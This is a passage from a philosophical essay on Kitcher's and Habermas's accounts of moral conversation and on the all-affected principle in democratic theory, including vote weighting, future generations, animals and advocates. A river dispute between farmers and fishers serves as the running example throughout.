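Suppose the farmers believe the fish need six units, the fishers believe they need eight, and no study has settled the matter. The two sides can still agree that the question is open, and each can recognise that a properly conducted conversation would support the other's proposal if the other were right about the fish. Kitcher calls this relation *conditional mutual engagement*, and he thinks the two sides should tolerate such differences. A group that favours one answer may try living by it, provided that its members are willing and that others have assessed the experiment, since not every experiment is permissible.

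This sets a limit on tolerance. It does not extend to a farmer who wants the water and does not care what happens to the fishers, because even if he were right about the fish, he would have responded only to his own wishes. Kitcher's proposal works best where groups can try out different answers separately, as households can with different ways of raising children, but the farmers and fishers share one river. If the farmers try out a guarantee of six units and the fish need eight, the fishers will bear the result of an experiment they never wanted, and the fish may not come back.

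Kitcher also ties this kind of tolerance to ignorance that both sides acknowledge. But the dispute over six or seven units might continue even if both sides knew everything about the river, because it is about how to weigh a farmer's gain against a fisher's security. For disagreements that nothing can resolve, he accepts a limited pluralism. Two moral traditions could each keep making progress forever without converging, and then neither side's claim would be true or false. A valley that needs one rule would still have to choose it some other way.

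Buchanan noticed that the people in this account hardly reason with one another, and Kitcher agreed that he had left something out. He proposed adding conditions on when participants must justify their proposals and what makes a justification good. For example, if the valley already forbids fouling a neighbour's well, a fisher could argue that draining the pools she depends on does the same kind of harm. A farmer would then have to accept the comparison or explain the difference, whereas mirroring alone would not require him to answer her.

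### Democratic contractualism

Kitcher presented the later version in lectures in Munich, which he published as *Moral Progress* (2021). *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* reduces its ideal conversation to three constraints: everyone potentially affected takes part, everyone has the best available information, and all regard one another with sympathy and as equals. The main novelty is an agenda. The 2011 account describes how people should talk, but says little about what should start the conversation or when it is over. Kellogg (2022), in his review *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists eleven principles, most of which fill this gap. In outline, an inquiry runs as follows:

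1. Some person or group resents a situation that the accepted morality permits.
2. The people who receive the complaint consider whether it is urgent. The test is whether a fully inclusive and informed deliberation among the different perspectives in their group, starting from a presumption of sympathy with the complainants, would endorse it as urgent.
3. An ideal conversation considers whether the situation really is a problem.
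4. The participants assess proposals. A proposal is a justified resolution if an ideal conversation would endorse the move from the old situation to the new one.
5. The change is progressive if people would keep it through an indefinite series of further justified resolutions.

Suppose the valley has already adopted the diversion rule and the seasonal workers complain. They do not have to show that the rule violates the valley's morality, because their complaint is about what that morality permits. This partly corrects the problem with filtering. They also do not have to overcome the suspicion that they are only after money, because the others must begin with sympathy for them.

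The valley may have more complaints than it can deal with. Under Kitcher's rule for choosing among urgent complaints, a group goes wrong only if it takes up one and passes over another that its members would unanimously rank as more urgent. The council may not start with a quarrel about stray dogs if everybody would put the workers' livelihoods first, but it may start with either if the members would be divided.

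When the residents consider proposals, they have to represent the people with a stake in the new situation as well as the old one. Suppose they consider ending the diversion and buying grain from the next valley. The diversion never affected the people there, but the proposal might raise the price of their bread, so their perspective now belongs in the conversation. Kellogg lists representing the perspectives of everyone with a stake, which is less demanding than having each of them take part.

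The remaining principles concern people who do not complain because they have come to accept their place, a condition Kitcher calls false consciousness. Societies should therefore periodically review the limits they set on what different groups may aspire to. They should also hold a second inquiry whenever someone uses those limits to argue that complainants do not deserve sympathy.

Kitcher sums up his definition of progress by saying that it "happens when justification sticks". So nobody can be certain at the time that a change is progress, because a later inquiry might reverse it. It is also unclear what has to last. Suppose the valley guarantees six units, and 30 years later better pumps allow the farmers to give up more water without loss, so the residents raise the guarantee to eight. They have not kept the earlier rule, yet adopting it was surely an improvement. Kitcher can reply that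 the lasting change was more general: farmers no longer ruin fishers for a small gain. He takes a similar view of moral truth, where he expects vague generalisations such as "It is wrong to initiate violence" to last while more exact rules are replaced.

The definition also does not assume that the series ends in a perfect morality. Kitcher compares morality with transport. Engineers have made travel faster and safer, and each advance has created new problems, such as the need to control traffic. They have clearly made progress without approaching an ideal transport system.

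### John Woolman and the people he did not ask

Kitcher's favourite historical case is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker. Woolman's employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote it, but recorded in his journal that he felt "afflicted in his mind". Over the following months he thought about it, talked to other Quakers and argued with defenders of slavery. He became convinced that slavery was wrong and spent much of his life travelling, preaching and writing against it.

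Kitcher doubts that Woolman discovered a moral fact, as a realist might say, in the way that Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays when he saw a screen glow. We can explain how the rays caused the glow and how the glow changed Röntgen's mind. But thousands of Woolman's contemporaries took part in sales of enslaved people untroubled, and Kitcher sees no plausible account of how the wrongness of slavery affected him and not them. Nor could Woolman settle the question by his unease alone, because he knew that others felt none and nothing showed that his own feeling was the correct one. On Kitcher's reading, he became confident only by testing that feeling in conversation.

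This is a good argument against sudden moral insight. It is less effective against a realist who thinks that people find moral truths slowly, by reasoning together. She can accept everything Kitcher says about Woolman's conversations and add that these conversations helped him see what was already true. Kitcher would ask her how talking, or anything else, gives people access to such facts, and he thinks no realist has given a satisfactory answer.

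The case also shows how far real progress has been from Kitcher's method. He admits that the conversation excluded enslaved people and that its participants had unequal power. Woolman's journal contains no vivid account of what slaves suffered and portrays no individual slave as a full character. By the standards of 2021 the conversation failed on inclusion, and by Kitcher's standards it also failed on information, since both sides argued from what they took to be God's will. He still counts the result as progress, because people came to recognise that ignoring the wishes of slaves was an altruism failure. This is consistent with his definition of progress, which depends on what justified resolutions would preserve, because a badly flawed conversation may still reach something they would preserve. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* quotes his advice to "compress the history, collapse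 the stereotypes, focus only on the heroes". He says an approximation to the ideal conversation will then emerge, but a reader who removes everything except the conversation will naturally conclude that conversation produced the progress.

One of the philosophers who comment on the lectures in *Moral Progress* makes this complaint, writing that much moral progress has been a history of power rather than conversation. Kellogg thinks both descriptions leave out how people change their habits. His example is assisted dying in the United States. Jack Kevorkian, a doctor, built a device that only the patient could activate, and a court convicted him of homicide in 1999. In Kellogg's view, the open conflict over Kevorkian's actions moved the debate beyond the choice between suicide and homicide, and many places now permit assisted death under set conditions. Testini adds that people often know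 what is right and still do not do it, so a lack of understanding may not be the problem.

Kitcher concedes much of this about the past. In his reply to the 2012 commentators, he attributes progress largely to "fortunate power relations", which made excluded people too loud to ignore. He offers his method so that future complainants need not wait until they are loud enough. This aim is reasonable, and the critics' history does not refute it, but the method starts to work only when the people who receive a complaint are willing to hear it. If the farmers refuse to meet the seasonal workers, Kitcher can tell the farmers they are mistaken, but the workers may still have to strike.

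### Kitcher and Habermas compared

In Mantzavinos's dialogue, a student tells the character named Kitcher that Apel and Habermas have already built their careers on the idea of an ideal conversation. Kitcher's theory overlaps a good deal with theirs, but it requires different things of the participants.

| | Habermas | Kitcher |
|---|---|---|
| **Role of sympathy** | Participants take up one another's perspectives and may revise how they see themselves | Participants change their own wishes in response to those of others |
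| **Role of argument** | Only the better reasons may move people to say yes or no | Small in the 2011 account; Kitcher later agreed to add requirements on reasoning |
| **Without consensus** | No moral verdict; people can turn to compromise, legislation or ethical discussion | People compare schemes of balancing, and tolerate some experiments |
| **Intended use** | To explain what makes a norm valid and to test disputed norms | To help people find moral problems and resolve them |

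Suppose a farmer can find no answer to a fisher's argument and accepts the minimum flow, though he feels nothing for her. He has done what Habermas asks if he has honestly considered the rule from her position. Kitcher would want him to care somewhat about her livelihood as well, and a farmer who cares will look for solutions that nobody has yet argued for. But people who are used to giving way will adjust their wishes more than people who are used to getting their own, so a conversation full of sympathy could favour whoever sympathises least. Habermas's participants have some protection from this, since a fisher can always ask for a reason. Kitcher would say that such a conversation is not mutual, and he intends his reviews of what people have learned not to ask for to help. But here again his theory needs the requirements on reasoning that he agreed to add.

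Julia Hermann reports in Justice Everywhere that Kitcher says his method, unlike those of Kant, Rawls and Habermas, is for real people in the real world. This is fairer to Rawls than to Habermas, who also wants the people concerned to argue in person. A better reason for Kitcher's claim is that he gives a society some guidance on which complaints to take up and tells it to look for those that nobody has made, whereas Habermas takes disputes as he finds them.

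### Can angry people take part?

Lalumera questions Kitcher's criteria for inclusion and the role he gives to expertise, and also raises the tension between including everyone and requiring virtuous participants. That tension could be serious in the river case. The farmers might have cheated a seasonal worker of her wages for years. She would know more than anyone about how they treat people who cannot vote, and she would have no sympathy for the farmers. If she takes part as she is, the participants are not mutually engaged. But if the others leave her out until she feels more kindly, the conversation no longer includes everyone affected and loses some of its best evidence.

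Lack of knowledge is the easier half of the problem. The worker does not need to understand hydrology before she arrives, because a hydrologist can explain the river to her and everyone else. Kitcher denies that there is moral expertise, but he welcomes people whose knowledge or skill can help a conversation, provided they have no authority to decide its outcome.

Kitcher could reply that his conditions on sympathy describe an ideal conversation and are not a test for admission to a real one. The worker's anger makes the conversation imperfect, as all real conversations are. He could add that the agenda does not place the same demands on everyone at the start. Those who receive a complaint owe the complainant sympathy before they decide whether she is right, but the principles do not require her to feel sympathy before she complains. The farmers also cannot easily dismiss her as unworthy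 of sympathy if they appeal to assumptions about what people like her should aspire to, because that appeal calls for a separate inquiry.

These replies largely remove the danger that sympathy will be used as an excuse to exclude people, but a difficulty remains at the end of the process. A resolution is justified if everyone would endorse it under ideal conditions, and under those conditions the worker would care about the farmers' interests. Suppose she rejects a settlement, and the others say that a more sympathetic version of her would accept it. They may be right if only bitterness is stopping her. But she may be refusing because she has learned that the farmers don't keep their promises, in which case her lack of sympathy is partly based on knowledge. The other participants can't always tell which explanation is correct, and the farmers have an interest in calling it bitterness.

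### Appeals to God's will

Kitcher says that most people who have ever lived got their moral principles from a source they believed was wiser and more powerful than themselves, usually a god. He also regards a conversation as defective if its participants believe that a transcendent being tells us what to do. His conditions therefore rule out, as factual errors, the reasons that many affected people consider most important. In the valley, a farmer who believes that God granted the river to the founding families cannot rely on that belief. A fisher who holds the river sacred fares worse under Kitcher's standard than under Habermas's, because Kitcher's treats her conviction as a mistake if it includes the belief that a god commands people to protect the river.

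Kitcher's most direct reply is that nobody may ask for the conversation to proceed on false beliefs. The fisher has to give up her error about the river if the farmers have to give up theirs about the fish. This reply helps only if there is no such god, or at least none who issues commands, and a believer won't accept that.

His objection to moral authority gives him a better reply. People who appeal to God's will usually claim that they, or their scriptures, have special access to it. Accepting this claim would give them an authority over the outcome that nobody else has. The fisher cannot check whether God granted the river to the farmers' ancestors, and the farmers could not check a rival prophet's claim that God had granted it to hers. Both an agnostic and a believer who distrusts prophets could accept this argument.

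John Hare, a philosopher who defends a divine command theory of ethics, questions whether the matter can be settled so neutrally. According to *John Hare's God's Command, 8.4.2, "Philip Kitcher"*, from Moral Apologetics, he argues that people form religious beliefs in ways that are natural but fallible, and that theology has its own means of correcting some of those beliefs. Whether these ways of forming beliefs put anyone in touch with God depends on whether God exists. Hare's argument shows that Kitcher cannot dismiss religious belief as unreliable without taking a side on that question. But it does not give the fisher a reason to accept the farmer's claim about the river, and a conversation that seeks everyone's agreement has to offer her one.

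Kitcher can also point out that his standard excludes a kind of reason rather than people. The others still have to mirror a believer's wish to worship at the river or to bring up her children in her faith. Many believers would find this inadequate. The farmer with the founding grant, for example, sees obedience to God as everyone's duty rather than as something he wants.

Kitcher's conditions would have made things difficult for Woolman too. He opposed slavery as a Christian, by arguing about Christian duty and the meaning of scripture, and the conditions would have barred both him and the slaveholders from arguing that way. Kitcher says that religion distorted their conversation, and it certainly supplied arguments for slavery. But religious argument was also how Woolman could reach the people he had to persuade.

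The 2021 principles may be less strict. In Kellogg's list, participants consider only proposals and supporting judgments that are "consistent with the best information available". An atheist may think this excludes divine commands as firmly as before, but a believer could argue that her faith contradicts nothing anyone has established. Kitcher could go further and treat the existence of God as an open question. Conditional mutual engagement would then extend to believers who would have responded properly to everyone's wishes if their beliefs were true, and secular participants would have reason to tolerate some religious ways of life they could not endorse. He does not, because he thinks the question is closed. Even if he did, this would not resolve the dispute over the river, where the farmer's belief would deprive the fishers of their living.

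## Who counts as affected, and who speaks for those who cannot?

Habermas and Kitcher both want a conversation that includes everyone a norm affects, and so far the valley's 520 living residents have done almost all the talking. But the farmers sell grain to bakers in the nearby towns, and the bakers' customers might pay slightly less for bread if the farmers could divert the river. The families on the estuary need the river to reach them. The conversation has no obvious limit unless somebody decides which effects count.

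Political theorists face a similar problem when they ask who should get a vote. According to the *all-affected principle*, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Its critics and defenders have examined the word "affected" more closely than Habermas or Kitcher did, so their arguments are useful here, although deciding who gets a vote differs from testing a norm.

### From Roman guardians to modern democracy

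The principle goes back to a maxim of Roman law, *quod omnes tangit ab omnibus approbari debet*, "what touches all should be approved by all". It comes from the code of the emperor Justinian, where, as Liberty Fund (2015) explains, it concerned guardianship, not government. When several guardians had charge of a child or of a person with a disability, all of them had to be summoned. In the Middle Ages people used the maxim to justify the power of early parliaments to bind those they represented.

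According to Fung and Gray in *The All-Affected Principle*, many theorists credit the modern version of the principle to the American political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. He doubted that anyone would find a better general principle of inclusion, and he saw it expressed in the slogan "No taxation without representation". He also recognized how far it could extend, recalling a friend in Latin America who had told him, half seriously, that people there should be able to vote in American elections because American politics affected their country so profoundly.

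*The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius 2004) gives an example in which the United States government wants to test a nuclear weapon and has two possible sites. Fallout from the first would kill and injure Americans in Nevada, and fallout from the second would do the same to Mexicans across the border. The government holds a referendum, and the Americans vote overwhelmingly for the second site. If only citizens are entitled to a say, nobody can fault this decision on democratic grounds. Under the all-affected principle, the decision is wrong because the Mexicans who would be harmed had no say in it.

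### Sharing power and testing a norm

Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, warns against confusing this principle with Habermas's (D). The all-affected principle distributes power by giving people a right to take part in making decisions, whereas (D) sets a condition on the norm itself, which everyone affected must be able to approve. Lagerspetz thinks a norm could meet this condition even if nobody ever consulted them. This fits the wording of (D), but not Habermas's insistence on each person's own yes or no. The two principles differ in this way on either reading of (D).

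Some objections to the all-affected principle therefore do not apply to the conversation test. One comes from a story by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, in which several people want to marry a woman who loves someone else. Her choice affects all of them, but it would be absurd to give them a vote on it. In a moral conversation, participants would consider whether everyone could accept a norm that lets people choose whom to marry. The disappointed suitors have the same freedom and could accept the norm, however much they dislike her choice.

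Large numbers are also less of a problem when a norm needs everyone's acceptance. Gould (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*, points out that if billions of people share a decision, each contributes next to nothing. That is true of votes, but a fisher who cannot accept such a norm counts for as much among eight billion people as among 520.

The vagueness of "affected" does carry over from voting to moral conversation. Lagerspetz mentions a religious fundamentalist who feels harmed when he thinks about his neighbours' homosexual relationships. If this counts as an effect on him, the all-affected principle gives him a vote on how they live. Under the conversation test, he would have to offer his neighbours a reason for living differently that they could accept. His discomfort is unlikely to be one, so he probably has no veto, even though Habermas's later wording of (U) includes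 people's values as well as their interests. Kitcher's participants could reach the same result by filtering out his wish, if they already agreed that people should not interfere in one another's private lives. A moral conversation can therefore admit more people than an electorate can, because those who join gain a chance to give and hear reasons but no share of power that they could misuse.

### Who decides who decides?

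Suppose the valley wants to decide democratically whether the seasonal workers may vote on the river. The residents could vote on it, but they would first have to know whether the workers may take part in that vote. Holding an earlier vote to settle this would raise the same question again. F. G. Whelan, one of the few theorists to discuss the problem at length before the 1990s, concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot solve it. Democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, so the group must exist before anyone can use it.

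Arrhenius gives Northern Ireland as an example. A treaty about its future could go to the voters of Northern Ireland, of the whole United Kingdom, or of the Irish Republic as well. A unionist and a nationalist may both be committed democrats and still disagree about which electorate is right. A referendum would not settle their disagreement, because the choice of electorate would probably determine the result.

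The all-affected principle decides who is included by a fact, such as whether the workers' livelihoods depend on the river, rather than by a vote. This seems to stop the regress, but people disagree about such facts and about which effects are serious enough to matter. Gould therefore thinks the regress can return as a question about who decides who is affected, and she adds that this gives people who already have power a chance to keep it. In the valley, the council would probably decide, and the farmers make up most of its voters.

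Arrhenius answers Whelan by distinguishing an ideal from a method for making decisions. A utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being without trying to calculate this every time she acts. Similarly, someone can use the all-affected principle to judge which workable arrangement comes closest to giving affected people a say. Whelan also complained that the principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius thinks this shows only that nobody could run elections that way. Habermas and Kitcher can give the same reply, since nobody could hold their ideal conversation either.

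The reply is not enough for someone who believes that the conversation's verdict makes norms correct. Whether cheaper bread is a serious enough effect to matter is partly a moral question. If only the conversation's verdict can settle moral questions, people must already be in the conversation to settle this one. The best solution is to start with everybody. Kitcher does this explicitly by including all human beings, and Habermas comes close by opening discourse to anyone who could make a relevant contribution. The participants can then agree that the price of bread matters little compared with a fisher's livelihood, and the bakers' customers will be there to object.

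### Why Goodin includes almost everyone

In 2007 the political theorist Robert Goodin reached a similar conclusion about voting, using an argument that Lagerspetz sets out. Suppose the council must either adopt the diversion rule or leave the river alone, and only people whose situation the decision actually changes may vote. If the rule passes, the fishers lose their living, so they had a right to vote. If it fails, nobody's situation changes, so nobody had that right. The council therefore could not draw up a list of voters until it knew the result.

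The natural remedy is to include everyone whom any of the options could affect. But the council could also spend the money for the diversion channel on a school in the next valley or a hospital abroad, so the possible pupils and patients have something at stake too. Any money or time used for one purpose could serve another. Goodin accepts that, in principle, the all-affected principle gives "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admits that this is impractical and wants to find the closest workable arrangement. In *Empowering Affected Interests*, edited by Fung and Gray, he explains that territorial electorates once seemed natural because people mostly affected those who lived near them, which is much less true now.

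Lagerspetz replies that an ideal without boundaries cannot help anyone draw them, even though theorists adopted the principle for that purpose. If all of humanity cannot vote on the river, it does not follow that the nation should decide instead of the valley just because the nation is larger, because the reasons against a world vote may also apply to a national one.

Goodin also claims that including too many people does no harm. Suppose a decision affects a thousand people, but another million vote on it too. He argues that the million, with nothing at stake, will vote at random, so their votes will cancel out and leave the decision to the thousand. Lagerspetz objects that people vote from prejudice or from a wish to interfere in other people's lives. Goodin's argument is weak even if the million do vote at random. Their votes would typically leave one side ahead by several hundred, enough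 to overturn a clear majority among the thousand.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to the moral test, which concerns what would happen if people generally followed the norm, so the fishers count as affected whether or not the council adopts it. But the group of affected people grows again when people compare a norm with its alternatives, as the 1983 version of (U) requires. Kitcher's participants likewise have to consider the people in the next valley as soon as somebody proposes to buy grain there.

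### Narrower circles

Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* describes the two main rivals to the all-affected principle. Under the *affinity principle*, which has the least support of the three, people who share a nationality, society or culture should decide together. Under the *all-subjected principle*, the people who should have a say are those subject to the decision, usually because a government can force them to comply. Warren's *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (2017) lists the political theorist Arash Abizadeh among the supporters of the all-subjected principle. Lagerspetz credits this principle with a large part in extending the vote. During the French Revolution, Olympe de Gouges argued from it that since the state could send women to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature.

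In the valley, the all-subjected principle gives a vote to the seasonal workers, who have to obey the rule while they are there. It leaves out the estuary families if they live under another council, even though the rule could ruin them. It may include some outsiders, because the valley uses force against them if it posts guards to turn away their fishing boats. Warren objects that the principle ignores the harm people suffer from decisions made beyond their borders. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it in any case.

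The all-subjected principle fits moral norms poorly. If moral norms bind people in general, as Rehg assumed, then everyone who can follow a norm is subject to them, and the principle includes a group as wide as Kitcher's. But a baby cannot follow a norm and so is not subject to one in this sense. The principle would therefore leave out some of the people who most need moral norms to protect them.

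Warren's own proposal, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), limits the interests that count to two he considers essential: *self-development*, or the chance to develop one's capacities, and *self-determination*, or the chance to govern one's own life and to share in governing what one does with others. Food, housing, education and security matter a great deal to both, but getting into a new film does not. The more a decision affects a person's essential interests, the stronger her claim to influence it, and she may exercise that influence by means other than a vote, such as protest, a lawsuit or an advocacy group. Warren argues that Goodin's conclusion then no longer follows, because it depends on giving an equal vote to anyone affected in any way.

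This is sensible advice for designing institutions, but as part of a moral test it settles some of the question in advance. The fishers' living is plainly an essential interest, and a little more water for a farmer may not be. If the farmers' gain did not count, the 120 people who stand to lose would decide alone, and they would have no reason to let the farmers take even the water the fish do not need. A farmer could also ask who decided that his harvest was inessential. Warren would refer him to a theory of social justice, which the people in the valley have not discussed.

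Miklosi argues in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* (2012) that inequality fully explains what troubles us when a decision affects people who had no chance to take part. If so, the estuary families have a complaint because the valley is in a superior position to them, not simply because its decisions affect them. The remedy might be to correct that inequality, which need not mean letting the families vote in the valley. Even if Miklosi is right about political power, Habermas and Kitcher have another reason to include the families, because on their view the diversion rule is not morally correct unless the families could accept it too.

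### Weighting votes by stake

Dahl noticed that the all-affected principle suggests unequal votes, because a decision may affect one person far more than another. Angell and Huseby (2020) accept this in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, and argue that a person's vote on each decision should be weighted by how much that decision affects her interests. They appeal to personal autonomy, the idea that people should be able to shape their own lives as far as possible.

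They illustrate this with three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters a great deal to a different person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, and nobody gets what matters most to her. If votes are weighted by stake, and each person's stake in her own proposal is greater than the other two people's combined stakes in it, all three pass.

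Weighting can also reverse the result in the valley. The table assumes that farmers vote for the diversion rule and that fishers and seasonal workers vote against it.

| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| **One vote each** | 400 | 120 |
| **Stake of 1 for each farmer, 5 for each fisher and worker** | 400 | 600 |
| **Stake of 1 for each farmer, 2 for each fisher and worker** | 400 | 240 |
| **Stakes of 1 and 5, but with 700 farmers** | 700 | 600 |

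The second and third rows differ only in how much a livelihood is worth compared with a slightly better harvest. Somebody has to set that figure before the vote, and whoever sets it may decide the result.

In *Double Voting*, Goodin and Tanasoca (2014) think that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting. They are concerned with dual citizens, who can vote in two countries. As Angell and Huseby describe it, Goodin and Tanasoca's proposal gives each person the same total voting power, which she can divide among the decisions that affect her. Suppose the valley makes five decisions in a year and everyone has five votes. If the farmers put one vote on each decision and the fishers and workers put all five on the river, the rule fails by 400 to 600. But the fishers and workers then have no votes left for the school or the road.

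Angell and Huseby object that this equalises voting power for its own sake instead of asking what people need it for. A fisher who also has a child at the school would have to choose which interest to protect. Goodin and Tanasoca can reply that weighting votes by stake would give more votes to people with more property. Angell and Huseby answer that a larger sum of money is not always a larger interest. A poor community that would lose the site of its traditional way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire who would lose more money on an investment. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor ones.

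Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would instead give extra weight to people who have less than justice entitles them to. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about what justice requires and should decide this together, and that assigning the weights in advance takes that decision away from them.

Tanasoca, in *Proportionality in its place*, considers having voters weigh interests as they deliberate, instead of weighting the votes themselves. Each person would have one vote, but before casting it would give more weight to the interests of people with more at stake. Kitcher's participants do something close to this when they use a scheme of balancing. But a farmer who deliberates this way can still leave the fishers in the minority if he judges their stake to be small.

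### Why acceptance is not a count

A test that requires everyone's acceptance differs from both an equal vote and a weighted one, as the last row of the table shows. If the valley had 700 farmers instead of 400, the weighted vote would favour the diversion rule, even though the fishers would lose the same amount as before and no farmer would gain more. A farmer who had no good answer to a fisher before the 300 newcomers arrived would still have none, since he could only tell her that more people now wanted the water.

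The same is true if fewer people lose. With one fisher and 400 farmers, her stake would have to be more than 400 times the average farmer's to outweigh theirs combined. In the conversation, her objection does not depend on how many others share it. The size of her loss still matters, because losing a livelihood is a much stronger reason to refuse a rule than losing a little water. But she can explain that reason, and others can question it, without anyone first turning it into a number.

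A vote also takes the options as given. People who need one another's acceptance have a reason to look for a better option, such as the guaranteed minimum flow. But they may not find one, whereas a vote nearly always produces a decision.

### People who do not yet exist

Everyone considered so far could at least vote or speak if the others let them. People who will live in the valley in 300 years can do neither. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, states the difficulty as a short argument:

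1. Everyone affected by a decision should take part in it.
2. Ordinary political decisions affect future people.
3. Future people cannot take part in present decisions.
4. Therefore the all-affected principle is wrong, or at least utopian.

Tännsjö saves the principle by rejecting the second premise. He relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit's observation that a major policy gradually changes whom people meet and marry, and when they conceive their children. Parfit thinks it plausible that after three centuries, nobody alive in a community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. If the valley diverts the river, some families will leave and others will arrive, and eventually every resident will owe her existence to the diversion. She may wish that there were fish in the river, but without the diversion she would never have lived. If her life is worth living, Tännsjö concludes,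 the decision has not made her worse off and so has not affected her. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*.

Tännsjö, a utilitarian, thinks the decision of the living could still be wrong even though it wrongs nobody in particular, and he would explain this by the total well-being it produces. The argument does not apply to the children and grandchildren of people alive today, because many of them will exist whatever people in the valley decide. For the more distant future, he recommends that voters look for the morally correct decision instead of trying to add up everyone's interests.

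That reply may work for a principle about voting, but it would weaken the conversation test. If later generations are not affected parties, (U) does not require that they could accept a norm. The diversion rule might then be valid because it satisfied everyone now alive, however much it damaged the river. Tännsjö himself thinks such a decision can be wrong, and a test of moral correctness ought to be able to explain why.

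Habermas and Kitcher could answer that a person can be glad to exist and still refuse to accept the rule that led to her existence. Suppose the rule is that each generation may use up whatever it finds useful in the river. A woman born in 300 years could object that the rule let her predecessors leave her much less than they had received. She need not claim that she herself could have had a better life. The reply is reasonable, but it gives up the ordinary idea that a rule harms a person only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. To include distant generations, a defender of the test must say that a rule can be bad for people in some other sense.

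Kitcher includes people not yet born, but which people will be born depends partly on what the conversation decides. Tännsjö imagines a choice between a policy that leads to ten billion very happy people and one that leads to eleven billion other people whose lives are barely worth living. If only those who will actually exist have representatives, the representatives will be content with either policy, since each produces people who are glad of it. If all the possible people have representatives with equal votes, the second policy wins by eleven billion votes to ten billion. Weighting the votes by how much each person has at stake makes the first policy win. But under that weighting, enough lives barely worth living would outweigh any smaller number of excellent ones, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö accepts that conclusion, but most people do not.

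A test of acceptance does even worse if it includes every possible person. Each representative could refuse any policy under which the people he represents would never exist, so no policy would pass. Kitcher's proposal is more plausible if participants ask what people could accept, whoever they turn out to be. Participants would then consider what anyone living beside the river is likely to need, rather than speak for particular individuals.

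### Infants and animals

A seasonal worker's baby daughter is an identifiable person who will go hungry if her mother loses her work, but she can neither accept a rule nor object to one. Lagerspetz leaves cases like hers aside by limiting the all-affected principle to competent adults. This limit makes sense for a rule about voting but less sense for a moral test, since it would be strange if a norm that let babies starve could be correct because every adult accepted it.

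Suppose otters also live along the river and starve when the fish die. Otters can suffer, so a norm can harm their interests, which makes them affected parties. But they can never accept or reject a norm. Kitcher's ideal conversation consists of human beings, so the otters depend on how far some of the participants respond to their needs. This may give them little protection, since, as Smith remarks, people can ignore animal pain without cooperating any less. If the farmers and fishers are all indifferent to otters, they can understand and sympathise with one another perfectly without ever mentioning the otters.

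A defender of the test could say that it applies only to what people owe one another, and that duties to animals need a different explanation. That is consistent, but acceptance would then no longer be the standard for all of morality. A utilitarian does not have this problem, because she counts the otters' suffering whether or not anybody speaks about it. Tännsjö, a utilitarian, says in passing that his scheme of representation would need some way to include sentient animals.

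### Who can correct an advocate?

The usual solution is to appoint an *advocate* to speak in the conversation for a party that cannot speak for itself. Habermas lets participants argue on behalf of absent people, and the principles in Kellogg's list require only that someone represent the perspectives of those with a stake. Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren, and later Andrew Dobson, proposed reserving legislative seats for representatives of future people. The Roman maxim about what touches all also began with advocates. A child's guardians had to be summoned, though their decisions presumably touched the child most.

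An ordinary representative has authority because the people she represents chose her, and they can dismiss her if she serves them badly. Lagerspetz argues that representation is a form of participation only if the represented can authorise it, so someone who speaks for the unborn may improve the decision, but the unborn do not take part through her. Tännsjö likewise argues that future people cannot hold their supposed representatives accountable. Kavka and Warren compare such representatives to lawyers and trustees, who often act for the dead or for particular people not yet born. The comparison shows that advocacy without consent is familiar, but a trustee usually has written instructions and a court that can remove him.

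The silent parties differ in how far they can later correct the people who spoke for them. The worker's daughter will be able to say in 20 years whether her advocate understood what she needed, though this may be too late to help her. Future residents will be able to criticize their advocate only after the advocate has died, and the otters will never be able to criticize theirs.

Other people can correct some of an advocate's mistakes sooner. If she claims that later generations will have plenty of fish, a hydrologist can show she is wrong. If the valley appoints several advocates for the same party, as a Roman child might have several guardians, they can challenge one another. These checks work well on claims about what someone needs, but less well on claims that someone would accept a compromise. An advocate might agree that later generations should have fewer fish in return for a better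 school, and no measurement of the river would show whether those generations would have made that bargain.

### An experiment with advocates for later groups

Researchers in Japan have tested whether an advocate changes what a group decides. In 2014 they recruited 210 students through Kochi University of Technology and analysed the choices of 180 of them. The students formed 12 chains, each with five groups of three, and each group stood for a generation. The first group in a chain could take 3,600 yen, which reduced the amounts on offer to every later group by 900 yen, or take 2,700 yen and leave those amounts unchanged. Each later group had the same kind of choice, with the amounts the earlier groups had left it. Each group had ten minutes to choose and to divide the money among its members.

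In seven of the chains, one member of each group drew a card that made her the advocate for later groups. She had to negotiate on their behalf, although her payment still came out of her own group's money. The other five chains had no advocates.

Only 7 of the 25 groups without an advocate (28%) chose the option that preserved the money for later groups, compared with 21 of the 35 groups with one (60%). The advocates also seem to have influenced the other members of their groups. Just before the decision, 36 of the 67 other members whose opinions the researchers recorded (54%) favoured that option, while 21 of 75 people (28%) did in the groups without an advocate.

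The difference is large, but the evidence is weaker than it would be from 60 independent groups. There were only 12 chains, and groups in the same chain may have influenced one another, because each could see on a whiteboard what the earlier groups in its chain had chosen. The advocates also had an easy task, since everyone knew that later groups would want more yen. An advocate in the valley would have to work out what people will want from a river in a century.

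Even with this easy task, 10 of the 33 advocates whose final opinions the researchers recorded favoured the option that took money from the people they spoke for. Some may have wanted the larger payment, and others may have given way to the rest of their group. A fisher could interrupt a spokesman who changed sides, but nobody from a later group could object, because each group entered the room only after the previous one had left.

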